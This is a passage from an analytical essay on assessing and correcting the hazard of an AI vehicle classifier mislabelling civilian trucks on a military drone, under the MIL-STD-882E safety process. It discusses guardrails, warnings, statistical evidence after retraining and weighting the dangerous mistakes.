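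The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "defect", but it has an odd result. Suppose the misordered names and the missing overhead views each cause the same operator to see the same wrong labels. The analyst would rate the misordered names High if no independent safeguard remained, but would have no rating for the missing views, even though the people in the truck would be in the same danger.

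The broad reading avoids this but stretches the meaning of "defect". In the last case, even the best possible classifier would count as defective, and a developer could reasonably object. The analyst could limit "defect" to designs that had a better available alternative, but would then have to show that one existed before rating the risk, which may take months.

A more practical solution is to use the criteria to rate consequences, not to assign blame. The number of remaining safeguards is the same under either reading. Since the appendix is guidance, a program could adopt this approach in its safety plan and state that a rating under Table B-I does not imply that anyone made a mistake. If a contractor insists on the narrow reading, the misclassification can still be recorded as a causal factor, which need not be a defect.

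Official guidance may eventually settle the matter. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 briefing from the Army's aviation and missile safety office, lists AI among the planned subjects of revision F of the standard. The office had also begun adapting its own software safety regulation for AI, including how it assesses "problem reports, anomalies, and defects". For hazards that do not result from failures, it recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a method built on Leveson's theory. For the truck, an analyst using this method would start from the operator's decision to attack and look for what could make it unsafe. The possible causes would include a wrong label, whether or not it was a defect.

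### Correcting the hazard

The program next works through the standard's order of precedence, which starts with removing the function. The display could mark vehicles without giving their type, so it could not mislead anyone with a wrong one. Losing the type labels might matter less than it seems, because analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven did in the Pentagon's figures. However, those figures do not include how long each took or how accurate analysts are when they use Maven's labels, and the combination may do better than either alone. An operator could still mistake a truck for a military vehicle without a label, so the program would have to keep a record for that hazard.

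If the labels are worth keeping, the next option is to retrain the network on more pictures of such trucks or, if people cannot identify the truck in the picture either, to change the sensor. Where real pictures are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones, but Kroll and Berzins warn that nobody can ensure these resemble what the system will encounter in a future conflict.

An independent check comes third. Devoid and Middendorf call such checks guardrails, software controls that usually block outputs outside specified limits. For example, the display could hide the vehicle type whenever the camera points more than 60 degrees below the horizon. This rule depends on the camera's angle, not the network's output. It is also ordinary code, so a reviewer can read it and a tester can try 59, 60 and 61 degrees. A rule like this would have stopped the Air Force program from labelling the overhead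 views. It would not catch a truck misclassified at a permitted angle, because that would require a second source of information about the vehicle.

The fourth option, a warning, is less promising. The obvious design alerts the operator when the network's confidence is low, but the Air Force program was confident even though it was wrong three times out of four. A lower threshold would not have triggered the warning, and a higher one would produce many false alarms, which operators learn to ignore. Kroll and Berzins cite a fatal train collision in Washington in 2009. An alarm had reported the faulty track circuit, but dispatchers were receiving about 8,000 such alarms a week.

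Training operators comes last. Kroll and Berzins cite research showing that people rate a machine's advice as worse than a person's, whatever its actual quality, yet follow it more often. They also warn that an operator who cannot understand or change what a system does may simply be the person who gets the blame. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

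Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports a more hopeful view from Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official. He thinks that if the service keeps AI to narrow uses, operators will still have a good sense of what the results should look like and can check them. Both views could be right in different settings, since an operator can check a label with a clear picture and several minutes but mostly cannot with a blurred picture and ten seconds. Training cannot give an operator more time or a clearer picture, so the program would have to change the equipment or the procedure first.

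### When retraining would justify closing the record

Suppose the program retrains the network. The old network misclassified 100 of 5,000 test images. The new one corrects 65 of these but misclassifies 40 that the old one got right, so it gets 75 wrong.

If the program had opened a separate record for each of the 100 images, it would now close 65 and appear to have solved 65% of the problem. But the number of wrong labels has fallen by only 25%, because there are 40 new mistakes. Those mistakes would have no records unless someone compared the two networks image by image.

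Kroll and Berzins argue that individual failures of such systems "cannot be corrected by pointwise fixes" and that developers must judge performance in the aggregate. The first claim is too strong if taken literally, because researchers have repaired networks so that every image on a list gets the right label. But the hazard concerns trucks that are not on any list, and the argument holds for those. Correcting the label on one picture is therefore not enough to close the record, because it doesn't show that the network will label other trucks correctly.

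Overall, the new network is better. Of the 105 images whose result changed, 65 improved and 40 got worse. If retraining had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The error rate fell from 2.0% to 1.5%, an improvement of 0.5 percentage points, give or take about 0.4. These results are valid only if the developers did not train on the 100 images. If they did, the network may have learned those images without getting better at others like them, and the program needs a new test set.

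A lower total can also hide an increase in the dangerous mistakes. Suppose the results divide as follows.

| Kind of mistake | Old network | Corrected | New mistakes | New network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicle labelled as military | 20 | 12 | 22 | 30 |
| Any other mistake | 80 | 53 | 18 | 45 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 40 | 75 |

The new network makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels 50% more civilian vehicles. If each of those mistakes counts as much as ten others, the weighted total rises from 280 to 345. The increase in mislabelled civilian vehicles is less certain than the overall improvement, because a split as uneven as 22 to 12 would occur by chance about one time in eight. Still, these results do not support the claim that the hazard has become smaller.

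Werner, Schumeg and colleagues (2024), in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models to Assure Reliable and Safe Systems*, recommend a safety score for Army weapons that weights each type of right or wrong answer by its consequences. They suggest basing the weights on the severity and probability ratings in MIL-STD-882E. They also point to the Army's practice of defining, for each system, which test incidents count as failures and how serious each one is. Setting these definitions before retraining would stop a program from choosing whichever measure improved.

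The following evidence would make a reasonable case for accepting the truck hazard after retraining:

1. **A limit on the dangerous mistake.** The program might require that the network label fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as military. If it makes no such mistake on 3,000 new pictures, the program can be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit. The pictures have to be independent, and 3,000 frames of one parked truck are closer to a single observation.
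2. **Separate results for important groups.** Kroll and Berzins stress that no algorithm can identify the right groups by itself, so people who know the vehicles and terrain have to choose them. Ten groups at 3,000 pictures each would need 30,000 pictures.
3. **A stated set of conditions, and something that enforces it.** Devoid and Middendorf warn that even a slight change in operating conditions can greatly change a component's success rate. Test results from oblique views support a decision about oblique views only, and the rule about the camera's angle would keep the system within them.
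4. **A test of the whole system.** Operators should work with the new labels under realistic time pressure, so that the program can measure how often a wrong label leads to a decision to attack. The National Academies, in a study of Air Force testing, expect users to compare an AI-enabled system with how it performed before it had AI. Here that means the same operators without the labels.
5. **A plan for watching the system in use.** New vehicles and new terrain will make the test set out of date. Kroll and Berzins therefore want any claim that a model suits the world to apply only for a stated period.

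Even all of this would not eliminate the hazard. A network that has made no dangerous mistake in 30,000 pictures may still make one, so the risk would remain at least Medium. An official would therefore have to accept the remaining risk, and should see the 40 new mistakes as well as the 65 corrections before signing. If the developers later retrain the network to recognise another type of vehicle, the program should reopen the record, because the weights on the drone will no longer be the ones it tested.
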